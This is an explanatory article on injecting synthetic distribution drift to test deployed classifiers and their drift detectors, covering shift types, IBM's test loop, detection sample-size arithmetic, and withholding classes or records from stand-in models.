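# Injecting synthetic drift to test deployed classifiers: the main types and what each one shows

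## What it means to inject drift into a classifier test

A classifier is a program that assigns each record to one class from a fixed list. A lender may use one to sort loan applications into likely repayers and likely defaulters, and a postal service may use one to read handwritten digits. Developers train it on records whose correct class, or label, they know, then measure how often it is right on records they held out from training. This measurement predicts performance in use well only if the records in use resemble the training records. A distribution shift is any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

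Data can look very different without harming a classifier's performance, and papers differ on whether such a shift counts as drift. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, a paper from IBM Research, use the word only for changes that affect the classifier's performance. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, count any change in the joint distribution as "concept drift", harmful or not.

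Injecting drift means causing such a change on purpose, by mixing chosen or altered records into ordinary test data. The share of injected records in a batch is the drift fraction, written ε. An auditor, the person or team testing the classifier and its monitoring, injects drift to see how both behave. Injected records may turn out to be harmless, so the auditor has to measure whether they are.

### Why testers make their own drift

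Testers rarely have examples of real drift that the classifier hasn't already seen, because a team that has such examples will usually train on them, as Ackerman and colleagues point out. Public data often haven't helped either. In *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021) note that the standard public credit datasets have no timestamps, so researchers could not train on older loans and test on newer ones. That became possible when LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender, released dated records.

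The labels needed to score a classifier's predictions can arrive late. In the Brazilian credit data of *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022), the label marks consumers who fall 30 days behind on a debt within three months of the prediction, so a team can't fully score today's predictions until those months have passed. In other settings, labels are expensive or the experts who could supply them are busy. Many teams therefore run a drift detector, which is software that compares recent data or outputs with a baseline and raises an alarm when they differ. But without labels, it is hard to check whether the detector works, because the record of alarms alone doesn't show whether an alarm was useful or a nuisance.

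The moment when a real drift began is also usually unknown. Cerqueira and colleagues describe two ways in which researchers have dealt with this. Some retrain the classifier after each alarm and see whether its predictions improve, but the result then depends on both the quality of the detector and the classifier's ability to adapt. Others use artificial data streams, where the moment of change is known by construction but the distributions are simpler than real ones. Cerqueira and colleagues' own design combines real data with a known moment of change. They take seven real datasets, shuffle each one to break up any existing drift, choose a random starting point between 50% and 80% of the way through, and alter the records that follow. They repeat this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. They acknowledge that shuffling also destroys seasonality and every other pattern in time.

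Even when a change in real data can be dated, its cause may be unclear. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) found a default rate of 15.6% among LendingClub loans from 2013 and 23.3% among those from 2016. The data release includes only loans whose outcomes were settled by some undocumented date, and it omits contract lengths. Borrowers may have become riskier, but the higher rate may also partly reflect which of the 2016 loans had been settled by that date. Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that these explanations cannot be separated using the data.

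They could plant a change of their own and see whether their diagnostics responded. They passed 5%, 15% and 30% of the 2016 records through a relabelling rule, and the diagnostics responded clearly only at 30%, and only for some of the models. A negative finding therefore doesn't rule out smaller changes of this kind, which could have been present without showing. The size of a planted change also has to be stated carefully. The rule left many labels as they were, so passing 30% of the records through it changed 9.2% of the labels.

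### Three ways for the data to change

A record has features x and label y. Their joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y|x)·P(x) = P(x|y)·P(y), and shifts are usually named according to which factor changes.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes while the rule linking inputs to labels, P(y|x), stays the same. Suppose wages rise, an example Qian and colleagues also use, and a lender starts to receive applications with incomes that were rare in its training data. This is a pure covariate shift only if an applicant with a given income and given debts is as likely to default as before. If prices rise along with wages, the same salary buys less, so the rule changes too.

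In a label shift, the class proportions P(y) change while the distribution of features within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, a recession raises the share of defaulters, but defaulters and repayers each fill in their forms as they did before. P(y|x) still changes, as a table of shift types in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) indicates, and this follows from Bayes' rule. If an applicant profile is twice as common among defaulters as among repayers, and the default rate rises from 15.6% to 23.3%, the probability that an applicant with that profile defaults rises from 0.27 to 0.38. A classifier that still returns 0.27 underestimates the risk.

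In a concept change, P(y|x), the rule relating inputs to labels, changes while P(x) stays the same. Suppose the lender raises its interest rates. The same people send in the same forms, but the monthly payments are higher and more of them default. If the inputs have the same distribution as before, then so does everything that a fixed classifier computes from them, including its answers and its confidence in them. A detector that receives only inputs or outputs therefore cannot detect the change, so the auditor needs labels.

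DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the guide to a software library for drift detection, notes that real events often involve all three changes at once.

Researchers disagree about whether a change in class proportions counts as drift. Ackerman and colleagues state that it does not and that it would not normally affect accuracy, whereas Cerqueira and colleagues include it among the four drifts they inject. Such a change can affect accuracy, because overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by how common the class is. Suppose a loan classifier is right about 95% of repayers and 40% of defaulters. If the default rate rises from 15.6% to 23.3%, its overall accuracy falls from 86.4% to 82.2%, even though its accuracy on each group is unchanged. Only a classifier that is equally accurate on every class is unaffected by such changes. IBM's own criterion for drift is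 an effect on performance, so the change in mix would count as drift in this example.

### Can the record exist, and does it still have a label?

To enter the system, an injected record only has to be format-legal, which means it has the right type and shape for the system to accept. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) contrasts classifiers with ordinary software on this point. A square-root function should raise an error when it receives a negative number, but an animal image classifier that receives a photograph of a car returns the name of an animal without an error.

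A stricter requirement is that the record be legal, meaning that the rules of its domain allow it to exist. For tables of data, *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) sorts such rules into arithmetic identities between columns, inequalities between columns, and restrictions on which categories may occur together. For example, a total must equal the sum of its parts. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) gives the example that a patient's lowest recorded blood pressure cannot exceed the highest. It also describes the constraint violation rate, which is the percentage of records that break at least one rule.

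Rules that link columns are easy to break, and the violations can be hard to spot. The Adult dataset, a standard table of personal records, stores education both as a diploma and as a number of years, and each of its 16 diplomas goes with exactly one number. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) reports on several programs that generated 32,561 artificial rows in imitation of this table. TabTreeFormer produced exactly 16 different pairs of diploma and years, as in the real table, but 61% of its rows paired a diploma with the wrong number. TabDiff got 0.19% of its rows wrong, or about 62 rows. Checking each column separately would miss all of these errors. A tester who alters one column by hand has less protection against them than these programs, which were built to imitate real rows. Correcting a row to satisfy one rule may also break another rule that uses the same column.

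An injected record also needs a meaningful label, which is one that a competent person would still assign to it after the injection. Riccio and Tonella studied five programs that generate test images, on three classification tasks and with 220 human assessors. Automated checks accepted 84% of the generated images as valid, but the images did not always keep the label of the image they started from. This is possible because Riccio and Tonella count an image as valid if a person can confidently assign it any label from the domain, even if it differs from the original. For example, if a program changes a handwritten 4 into a clear 9, the image is still valid, but a tester who keeps the label 4 will count the correct answer "9" as an error. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) therefore measures validity and label preservation separately. Assessors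 first judge whether an image that caused an error is valid, and the study then counts how many of the valid images kept their label.

Realism is also a separate issue. Riccio and Tonella remark that a digitally altered image of a dog may look completely unrealistic and still be recognisable as a dog.

Their test relies on human eyesight, so it carries over poorly to loans. If a tester doubles the income on an application, nobody can tell by looking at it whether that applicant would have repaid. The original label records whether a real borrower later repaid, and no such outcome exists for the altered application. An altered loan record can therefore be both format-legal and entirely legal even though its label is now a guess.

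### The IBM test loop

Ackerman and colleagues built a framework that makes drift injection a repeatable measurement. They use it to test a simple detector, which they call an "auditor".

The loop starts from a baseline, a set of records that the team assumes are typical of future data and on which it has judged the classifier's performance satisfactory. For each record, the classifier outputs a class and a score for that class, called the winning-label confidence. The detector stores these scores and doesn't need the inputs or the true labels.

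Next the testers assemble a production window, the later batch that the detector will compare with the baseline. They draw it from records that they didn't use for training or the baseline, and they make a chosen fraction of it injected records. They keep the classes in the remaining, ordinary records in their original ratio. For example, if the baseline is 70% repayers and 30% defaulters, and 100 of the window's 1,000 records are injected, the other 900 should be 630 repayers and 270 defaulters. If the testers instead made room by removing 100 repayers, one-third of the ordinary records would be defaulters, and the detector might raise an alarm because of that change rather than the injected records.

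The detector then applies a two-sample test to the two sets of confidence scores. The test calculates how improbable their difference would be if both sets came from the same distribution, and the detector raises an alarm if that probability is low enough. According to Ackerman and colleagues, suitable tests include the t-test, which compares averages, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions.

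A single window is weak evidence because a different draw of records might have given a different result, so the testers run at least 50 simulations at each drift fraction. They count the drift as detected if at least half of the runs end in an alarm. They raise the fraction step by step and report the lowest one at which the detector consistently finds drift.

Requiring an alarm in only half the runs is a lenient standard, because a detector that just meets it misses about half the windows with that much drift. The count is also imprecise, since a detector with a true alarm rate of 40% would still reach 25 alarms in 50 runs about one time in ten. The result can't be interpreted without a run at ε = 0, because a detector that raised an alarm at every window would pass at every level.

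The framework offers six ways to obtain the injected records:

1. The testers train a classifier without any records of one class, and then inject records of that class.
2. They leave out of training all records that meet some rule, such as the top tenth by the value of one feature, and inject those.
3. They inject data from another domain in an acceptable format, such as a grey-scale picture of a cat sent to a classifier of grey-scale digits.
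4. They inject records with random values in an acceptable format, such as an image made of random grey pixels.
5. They apply a function to the features of ordinary records, for example by multiplying a value by a constant.
6. They transform records in a way that should leave the label alone, for example by rotating a picture of a dog.

Simulating drift by withholding a class or a group of records requires training a copy of the classifier without that data. The test then runs on this copy, not on the deployed classifier.

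Ackerman and colleagues ran the loop on MNIST (70,000 images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes), and 887,000 LendingClub loans with 75 features each. For the loans, the classifier had to predict which of seven grades each one had, whereas Shoeibi and colleagues predicted default using data from the same lender.

The loop fixes the window size in advance, but in deployment records arrive one at a time. A team that reran an ordinary test after every arrival would get far more false alarms than the test's nominal rate suggests. Ackerman and colleagues therefore added a sequential experiment, using statistical methods designed for repeated testing. The methods receive confidence scores in samples of 20. The first 50 samples are clean. Over the next 20 samples, the number of injected records rises by one per sample, from one to 20, and all records after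 that are injected. They ran the sequence 300 times and recorded when each method raised an alarm.

A sequential experiment tests how soon a detector finds a drift rather than how small a drift it can find. The framework of Cerqueira and colleagues is an example. In their gradual drifts, the probability of altering a record rises linearly from 0 at the onset to 1 at the end of the transition. An alarm counts as correct only if it comes after the onset and before a preset deadline.

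### A result for the classifier and a result for the detector

Each pass through the loop tests both the classifier and the drift detector. The auditor can measure the classifier's accuracy by comparing its answers with the true labels, and can also record whether the detector raised an alarm. Neither result is evidence of how well the other program works.

A classifier may fail without the detector raising an alarm. According to DataEval's guide, detectors that rely on uncertainty miss any shift that the classifier gets wrong with confidence. Ackerman and colleagues recall a well-known picture of a panda that a classifier labelled correctly with about 60% confidence. After someone added noise, the classifier labelled the picture a gibbon with more than 99% confidence. A two-sided comparison of confidence scores can detect a rise as well as a fall, so a batch of such pictures might still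 trigger an alarm. But it would miss a batch of wrong answers whose scores are spread like those of the baseline. A detector can also raise an alarm at records that the classifier handles well.

To report the classifier's accuracy, the auditor needs a meaningful label for every injected record, or at least the knowledge that no class on the classifier's list could be right. A confidence detector never receives the label, so the auditor can still test it with unlabeled records.

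The independence is limited because a detector of this kind uses the classifier's scores. In the IBM digit experiments, detection was weaker with the less accurate of two classifiers. A detector's test result therefore applies only to the classifier it was tested with, and the auditor has to repeat the test when that classifier is replaced.

### The arithmetic of a mixture

A window with injected records is a mixture, and much of what happens in the loop follows from that alone. Let a0 be the accuracy on ordinary records and a1 the accuracy on injected ones. Then

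accuracy of the window = (1 − ε)·a0 + ε·a1.

If a classifier is right on 95% of the original records and wrong on every injected record, a window with 10% injected records scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 85.5%. If it were right on about half of the injected records, the window would score about 90.5%. The loss in accuracy is always ε·(a0 − a1), where ε is the fraction of records injected, a0 is the accuracy on original records, and a1 is the accuracy on injected records. When a1 equals a0, the loss is zero and the shift is harmless.

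The detector compares two sets of confidence scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For each set, a curve shows the share of records at or below every possible score, and the distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift monitoring, calls the test based on this distance the most prominent classical two-sample test in the field. The test handles only one dimension, so on raw data it has to be run on each feature separately, and it misses changes that affect only the correlations between features. Confidence scores are one-dimensional, so the test can be applied to them directly.

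Let F0 be the curve for ordinary records, which covers the baseline too, and F1 the curve for injected records. The curve for the window is G = (1 − ε)·F0 + ε·F1. Subtract it from the baseline curve and most of it cancels:

F0 − G = ε·(F0 − F1).

This holds at every score, including the one where the gap is widest, so the distance between baseline and window is ε times the distance between baseline and injected records.

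Suppose 10% of baseline records and 70% of injected records have a confidence below 0.8, and the gap between them is no wider at any other threshold. The distance between the two kinds of record is then 0.6, which is large. If injected records make up 10% of the window, the distance between the baseline and the window is only 0.06.

Whether the test responds to a distance of 0.06 depends on the number of records. For large samples of sizes m and n, it raises an alarm at the 5% level when the observed distance exceeds 1.358·√((m + n)/(m·n)), or 1.358·√(2/n) when both samples have size n. Setting this last threshold equal to 0.6·ε and solving for n gives the last column below. The accuracies assume that the classifier gets 95% of ordinary records right and all injected records wrong.

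| Drift fraction ε | Accuracy of the window | Distance, baseline to window | Records needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 76.0% | 0.120 | about 256 |
| 0.10 | 85.5% | 0.060 | about 1,025 |
| 0.05 | 90.3% | 0.030 | about 4,100 |
| 0.02 | 93.1% | 0.012 | about 25,600 |
| 0.01 | 94.1% | 0.006 | about 102,500 |

Halving the drift fraction quadruples the number of records needed to detect it. Huang (2020), in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, proves the general form of this for the case where the affected records are shifted upwards by a fixed amount, as when a treatment works on only a few of the patients who receive it. Detection depends on the product of √n, ε and the distance between the two components of the mixture, where n is the sample size and ε is the fraction of records affected. If that product grows without limit as the samples grow,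 the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test eventually detects the mixture almost surely, and if it shrinks to zero, the test is powerless. Huang also shows that the higher criticism test can find some very sparse mixtures that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test cannot, because it gives more weight to the extremes of the distribution. If a detector raises no alarm, the auditor may therefore have chosen an unsuitable test.

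At the sample sizes in the table, the expected distance equals the threshold, but detection isn't guaranteed because chance pushes the observed distance above the threshold in some windows and below it in others. The test should raise an alarm in roughly half of the windows, perhaps somewhat more, since it picks out the widest gap wherever that falls. This is about where the IBM rule would start to call the drift detected. *On approximate validation of models* (2019) also uses the 50% point as a yardstick, but for a different purpose. It treats a statistical model as useful up to the sample size at which a test would reject it half the time. Detecting drift more often takes more data. In the example with 10% and 70% of scores below 0.8, a rough normal approximation suggests that 90% detection at ε = 0.10 requires about 1,800 records in each sample.

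With a baseline so large that its own sampling error vanishes, the threshold falls to 1.358/√n, and the window at ε = 0.10 needs about 512 records instead of 1,025. Adding more baseline data can't reduce the window any further.

Very large windows cause the opposite problem. With about 100,000 records in each sample, the test starts to detect drift when only 1% of the records are injected, even though they lower the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. To keep such trivial differences from setting off alarms, one DataEval detector, which tests for a change in average reconstruction error, computes as if the batch held at most 75 records.

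The two formulas share only ε. Accuracy also depends on a1 and the alarm on the distance, and these two can vary independently. If the classifier gets every injected record wrong, but the records' scores are so ordinary that their distance from the baseline is 0.1, then at ε = 0.10 accuracy falls to 85.5%, while the test needs about 36,900 records in each sample to reach its threshold. If the classifier instead gets 95% of the injected records right and the distance is 0.6, accuracy does not change at the same ε, and the test again needs 1,025 records in each sample.

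## Withholding a class

A classifier can receive new kinds of record after training. A program that sorts plankton images into ten groups will eventually receive an image of an organism from an eleventh, which it can only assign to one of the ten. A tester who has no examples of the eleventh group can create a similar situation by withholding one of the ten from training and then treating it as new.

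The tester removes one class, c, from the training data and trains a new copy of the classifier on the rest, using the same method and settings. They run the IBM test loop on this copy, called the stand-in model, taking the baseline and the ordinary records from the remaining classes and injecting a rising share of records of c. They repeat this for every class, withholding one at a time and training a new stand-in model each time. A classifier for ten digits therefore needs ten stand-in models, each trained on nine digits.

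The injected records are unaltered, so they are all legal, and their labels are as reliable as any others in the dataset. The stand-in model gets every one of them wrong because c is not one of its possible answers. Its accuracy on injected records, a1, is therefore zero, and its accuracy on the window is (1 − ε)·a0. The tester can calculate this loss in advance, so running the test mainly gives information about the detector.

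All this assumes that the classes do not overlap. Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, withheld seizure types from a classifier of brain recordings. Two of their types are catch-alls for seizures without distinguishing features, and they overlap with the more specific types. If a tester withholds a catch-all and the stand-in model predicts a specific type, the prediction counts as an error but may be close to correct. Loan grades have a milder version of this problem because they are ordered. If the tester withholds the third grade, "second" or "fourth" is the closest available prediction, but either one lowers accuracy as much as any other mistake.

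Images gathered elsewhere to serve as unknowns can be less accurately labelled than a withheld class. *COSTARR* (2025), a paper on recognising unknown images, compares images labelled "unknown" with training images of the class that the network chose for them, and finds that some do show that class. A detector that correctly accepts such an image as known is marked wrong. Withholding a class from a single, carefully labelled dataset mostly avoids this problem, although a photograph may still contain both a withheld object and a known one.

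### The IBM results of 2021

Ackerman and colleagues withheld each class in turn from three datasets. The table gives the lowest drift fraction at which at least half of the runs ended in an alarm. Values for individual classes are rounded to whole percentages.

| Data | Classifier | Easiest class to detect | Hardest class to detect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Logistic regression | 2% | 7% | 4.0% |
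| MNIST digits | Neural network | 1% | 2% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | Neural network | 6% | "car", never detected; 14% among the rest | 8.4% |
| Loan grades | Random forest | 1% | 3% | 1.6% |

Logistic regression reached 92% accuracy on the digits, the digit network 99%, and the CIFAR-10 network 75%, well below what good classifiers had achieved on that dataset by then. If the stand-in models were about as accurate, a window at the average threshold had already lost about 3.7 percentage points of accuracy for logistic regression, 1.1 for the digit network and 6.3 for the CIFAR-10 network. The thresholds depend on the size of the window, so an auditor can't apply them to a system that compares larger or smaller batches.

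The detector never flagged cars when they were the withheld class. A window with 15% cars would have lowered accuracy from 75% to about 64% without a dependable alarm. The published CIFAR-10 average threshold is 8.38%, which fits whole-number thresholds from eight models (67 divided by 8) but not from nine or ten. It therefore seems to leave out "car", which has no threshold to include. A reader who sees only the average will think the detector more dependable than it was, so the individual thresholds and the number of failures are more useful.

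### Is there a default class?

Ackerman and colleagues noticed that stand-in models were often highly confident in the wrong labels they gave withheld records. When they withheld "cat" and then injected cats, the number of images labelled "car" rose. They suggest that a classifier may have a default class, which it picks when no other class clearly fits, and offer two possible explanations for this.

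In the first account, the confidence in a class is the sum of a learned part, which depends on the record, and a prior part, which doesn't. An unfamiliar record produces a similar learned part for every class, so the prior part determines the prediction. If the prior part is much higher for one class, the classifier predicts that class with high confidence. In the second account, each class occupies a region of the feature space, and most records of the new class fall inside the region of one known class. Ackerman and colleagues suggested both accounts as possibilities but tested neither.

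If the prior is responsible, one class should absorb whatever the tester withholds, because a prior is the same for every record. If regions are responsible, different withheld classes may end up in different known classes. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The researchers trained classifiers on some plankton categories and tested them on others, in three datasets. Each unknown category went mostly to one or a few known classes, which differed between categories. In one dataset, bivalves went mainly to gastropods, while fibres often went to a group of copepods.

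This pattern fits the region-based account better. It doesn't refute the account based on class frequency, because Chen and colleagues weighted the classes during training to compensate for unequal numbers, which would weaken any prior that favoured common classes. But CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images of every class, so class frequency can't explain why "car" absorbed extra images there.

Regions might also explain why the detector missed cars. If the stand-in model labelled cars as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks, the confidence scores would hardly change. This is a guess, but an auditor can check such guesses by reporting which classes the model assigned to the withheld records and with what confidence.

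Ackerman and colleagues also tried to exploit the default class with a second detector, which looked for a class that the classifier was choosing unusually often. All the standard outlier tests they used raised alarms on windows without drift. With the digit 0 withheld, for example, every test marked the digit 1 as an outlier in clean data. The tests compared the classes with one another, so they could flag a class that was merely common. Comparing each class with its own share in the baseline would avoid this error, but the detector would also react to ordinary changes in class proportions.

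A detector that compares whole windows can pick up unknown records even when the classifier is highly confident about many of them. In the three plankton datasets, 28.0%, 50.4% and 38.5% of unknown images had a confidence above 0.90, even though the classifiers were 96% to 98% accurate on known classes. Among known images, the shares were 89.2%, 91.4% and 91.6%. The gaps between known and unknown images at 0.90 were 0.61, 0.41 and 0.53, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is at least as large in each case. By the formula for mixtures, if 10% of the images in the window are unknown, the detector needs about 1,000 records in each sample to reach the 5% threshold with a gap of 0.61, and about 2,200 with a gap of 0.41.

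### Similar and dissimilar classes

The thresholds in the IBM table vary a good deal with the class withheld. Researchers in open-set recognition have studied why. An open-set classifier has to sort records of known classes and reject records of unknown ones, so it makes a decision about each record, whereas the IBM detector makes one per window. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known record gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

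Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained three methods on standard image datasets with some classes withheld. Accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the unknown ones rose together, with a correlation of 0.95. Across many network designs on ImageNet, a much larger collection, the correlation was weaker, at 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. The IBM digit experiments are consistent with this, since the detector needed more drift when the classifier was less accurate.

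Other tests controlled how similar the withheld classes were to the known ones. The bird test used 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape, to sort the withheld species by how much they had in common with the known species. Each image was scored by its maximum logit, the largest raw class score before the scores are converted into proportions. AUROC was lower when the withheld classes were similar to the known ones than when they were dissimilar, falling from 0.883 to 0.793 for birds and from 0.907 to 0.823 for aircraft. For ImageNet, where similarity was measured by distance in a tree of concepts, it fell from 0.787 to 0.728. The number of unknown classes mattered much less, since going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen classes lowered AUROC by only about 0.006.

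Unknowns that come from the same source as the known records can be especially hard to detect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unknown images from ImageNet's validation set. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the best of 21 detectors wrongly accepted 16.9% of the unknowns in NINCO, a hand-cleaned benchmark, and 3.8 times that share of the unknowns in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Vaze and colleagues warn that when the unknown classes come from another dataset, a model may respond to differences in low-level image properties rather than to new content. A class withheld from the classifier's own dataset gives a detector fewer such clues, so it is usually a stricter test than images from an unrelated collection.

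Similarity doesn't produce one ranking of difficulty that holds for every detector. *Hi-OSCAR* (2025), a study of programs that recognise human activities, examined three withheld classes closely, and each was the hardest for at least one method. An auditor who withholds only the class that looks hardest may therefore miss the one that is hardest for the detector being tested.

### From the stand-in model to the deployed classifier

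The stand-in model is trained without class c, which the deployed classifier was trained on. If the detector misses cars when used with a stand-in model, the deployed classifier may still recognise them. The worry is that the detector could also miss some future class that is new to the deployed classifier. This is an argument by analogy from a nine-class classifier given a tenth class to a ten-class classifier given an eleventh.

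Injecting c into the deployed classifier without retraining can give misleading results, because the classifier has already trained on c. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector that switches off parts of a document classifier and measures how its internal representation responds. The first test used memos as the unknown class, although the classifier had trained on memos and the detector's baseline contained them. The AUROC was 0.326, meaning the detector tended to score memos as more familiar than ordinary documents. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the classifier, the same class scored 0.911. Three other withheld classes scored between 0.818 and 0.891, and the figures for all four withheld classes are averages over five retrained models. An alternative that needs no retraining is to inject a class the deployed classifier has never seen.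 Balachandran did this with advertisements and got 0.936.

The baseline needs as much care as the training data. Suppose a tester retrains without c but leaves c in the baseline at its usual share, s. Both the baseline and the window are now mixtures of ordinary and withheld records, and the difference between their confidence curves is

(ε − s)·(F0 − F1).

In a dataset with ten equally common classes, s is 0.10. At a drift fraction of 10%, the expected distance is then zero, so the detector will miss the drift however many records it receives, even though the stand-in model misclassifies every injected record.

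Results from the stand-in model apply to the deployed classifier only if the two share the same design, training procedure, preprocessing and remaining training data. If developers chose the deployed classifier's settings by a search, the tester should reuse those settings or repeat the search. Even then, the two can differ in ways that affect detection. The accuracy of Bakhtiarvand and colleagues' stand-in models on the remaining seizure types ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, depending on which type they withheld. Since accuracy and detection tend to rise together, a stand-in weaker than the deployed classifier probably makes detection look harder than it is, and a stronger one makes it look easier.

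The auditor should therefore report both models' accuracy on each remaining class, their confidence scores on the same ordinary records, and the detector's alarm rate at ε = 0. A small difference is normal because the deployed classifier has one more class to choose from. If the stand-in model is much more or less confident than the deployed classifier, its detection threshold is weak evidence about the deployed system. Training each stand-in model several times from different random starting points shows how much of the variation is due to chance. The seizure study also divided the patients differently in each repetition, and accuracy ranged from 0.43 to 0.86 across all the models.

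Bakhtiarvand and colleagues also tested the analogy fairly directly. They withheld each of four common seizure types in turn, then tested the same models on four rare types that none of the models had trained on. Averaged over seven scoring methods, AUROC was 0.57 for the withheld types and 0.62 for the rare ones, so withholding a known type slightly underestimated how well the models detected the rare types. The order reversed when they withheld tonic-clonic seizures. Those models detected the rare types at close to chance, with AUROC between 0.48 and 0.55, and the withheld type somewhat better.

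All the rare seizures came from patients who were absent from training, so a detector might have picked up the new patient rather than the new type of seizure. When Bakhtiarvand and colleagues withheld one of the catch-all types, a standard score reached an AUROC of 0.60 for new patients and only 0.51 for patients whose other seizures were in the training data. The other catch-all type showed no such difference. The same problem arises in other data if the withheld class comes mostly from one camera, branch or year. Comparing withheld records from familiar and unfamiliar sources shows how much detection depends on the source.

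### Pretrained models may already know the class

The procedure assumes that if the tester deletes c from the training data, no examples of c influence the model. This holds for a random forest trained only on a lender's own records. But many image classifiers start from a network that someone else pretrained on a huge dataset. Developers then train only part of that network on their own classes. The tester can delete c from this second stage, but usually can't repeat the first stage without it.

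Vaze and colleagues ran into this problem. One of their ImageNet models did not follow the general relation between accuracy and open-set performance, and they note that it benefited from pretraining on categories that the test treated as unseen. For birds, cars and aircraft, they used a network pretrained on images of places instead of ImageNet, because ImageNet contains some of the same classes. Few teams could do this with a deployed classifier, since changing the pretraining produces a substantially different system.

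Pretrained models vary widely in how much they already recognise. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 vision–language models, which learn from images paired with text, on 30,752 images of unusual concepts. They counted a concept as recognised if the strength of the model's match between concept and image exceeded a threshold set for that model. Recognition rates ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%. A class missing from two classifiers' label lists can therefore be familiar to one and unfamiliar to the other.

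The choice of pretrained network also has a large effect on open-set results. *Open Horizons* (2025) tested three networks left unchanged after pretraining and reported AUROCs, based on winning-label confidence, of 0.601 for ResNet-50, 0.657 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, and 0.845 for CLIP, a vision–language model. CLIP may have better features in general, or it may have seen the supposedly unknown classes during pretraining, and these scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

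Wide exposure doesn't guarantee good rejection of unknown classes either. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tests systems that identify nearly identical statues by finding the most similar reference photograph. Removing all photographs of a statue makes it unknown to the system without retraining. Among three networks, CLIP had the lowest AUROC at 0.806, compared with 0.896 for DINOv2 and 0.926 for DINOv3. At thresholds that accepted 90% of known statues, CLIP accepted 67.4% of unknown ones and DINOv3 accepted 21.6%.

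For classifiers that receive their list of classes as text, the tester can withhold a class by leaving its name off the list. This requires no retraining, so the model tested is the one that users would have. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested six such classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet images. It ran each image once with all 1,000 class names and once without the correct name, so every answer in the second run was an error. With a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first run, only 46% to 58% of all the answers kept were correct. These percentages depend on the proportion of correct answers to errors before the threshold was applied. The published counts imply that the thresholds let through between 53% and 69% of the errors.

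A tester can withhold a class from a pretrained model's list of answers or from its final training, but not from its pretraining. Whether this spoils the test depends on the drift the team expects. If a wildlife classifier may be given images of a well-known animal that is missing from its list, the pretraining data probably included that animal too, and the test is fair. If the new class is a device invented after the pretraining data were collected, a withheld class that appeared in those data is likely to be easier to detect than the new device.

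### Removing a class from the window

The reverse operation removes a class from the production window and leaves the classifier unchanged. The tester needs no stand-in model, and every record in the window belongs to a class the classifier was trained on. If the tester removes records regardless of their features, only the class proportions change, so this is a label shift.

Such a shift changes overall accuracy when the classifier is better at one class than another, as in the example of repayers and defaulters, although Ackerman and colleagues say that it normally would not. With two classes, the change in accuracy is the change in proportions multiplied by the difference between the two accuracies. If a classifier correctly labels 99% of the records in one class and 80% of those in the other, moving from a 90/10 mix to a 50/50 mix lowers accuracy by 0.4 × 19 = 7.6 points, from 97.1% to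 89.5%.

If a class with share π and accuracy a disappears from a window whose accuracy was A, the accuracy changes by

π·(A − a)/(1 − π).

Withholding a class therefore raises total accuracy if the classifier does worse on that class than it does overall, and lowers it if the classifier does better. In the 90/10 example, removing the class with 80% accuracy raises the total from 97.1% to 99%, and removing the class with 99% accuracy lowers it to 80%. Whatever the mix, the total stays between the lowest and highest per-class accuracies, so an auditor can use the baseline figures for each class to work out how far it could move.

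The claim that class proportions normally don't affect accuracy is also hard to reconcile with Ackerman and colleagues' own first type of drift. When a tester gives a stand-in model the withheld cats, the share of cats rises from zero to ε, but the cats themselves and the records of every other class don't change. This change in class proportions always lowers accuracy, because the model misclassifies every cat.

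## Withholding records that meet a selection rule

A stand-in model misclassifies every record of a withheld class because that class is not among the labels it can predict. If the tester instead withholds records by their features, such as all loans above a certain amount, the correct label is still available to the model. The model may then classify the injected records correctly, so the tester has to measure how often it does.

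Ackerman and colleagues withheld the largest tenth of the LendingClub loans, trained a random forest to predict the grades of the rest, and then injected the large loans in rising proportions. Because these are real, unaltered records, they are valid and their labels still hold. The detector found the drift when large loans made up less than 1% of the window, the lowest threshold in the paper for any kind of drift. This result comes from one rule and one model, whereas the class experiment on the same loans used seven models.

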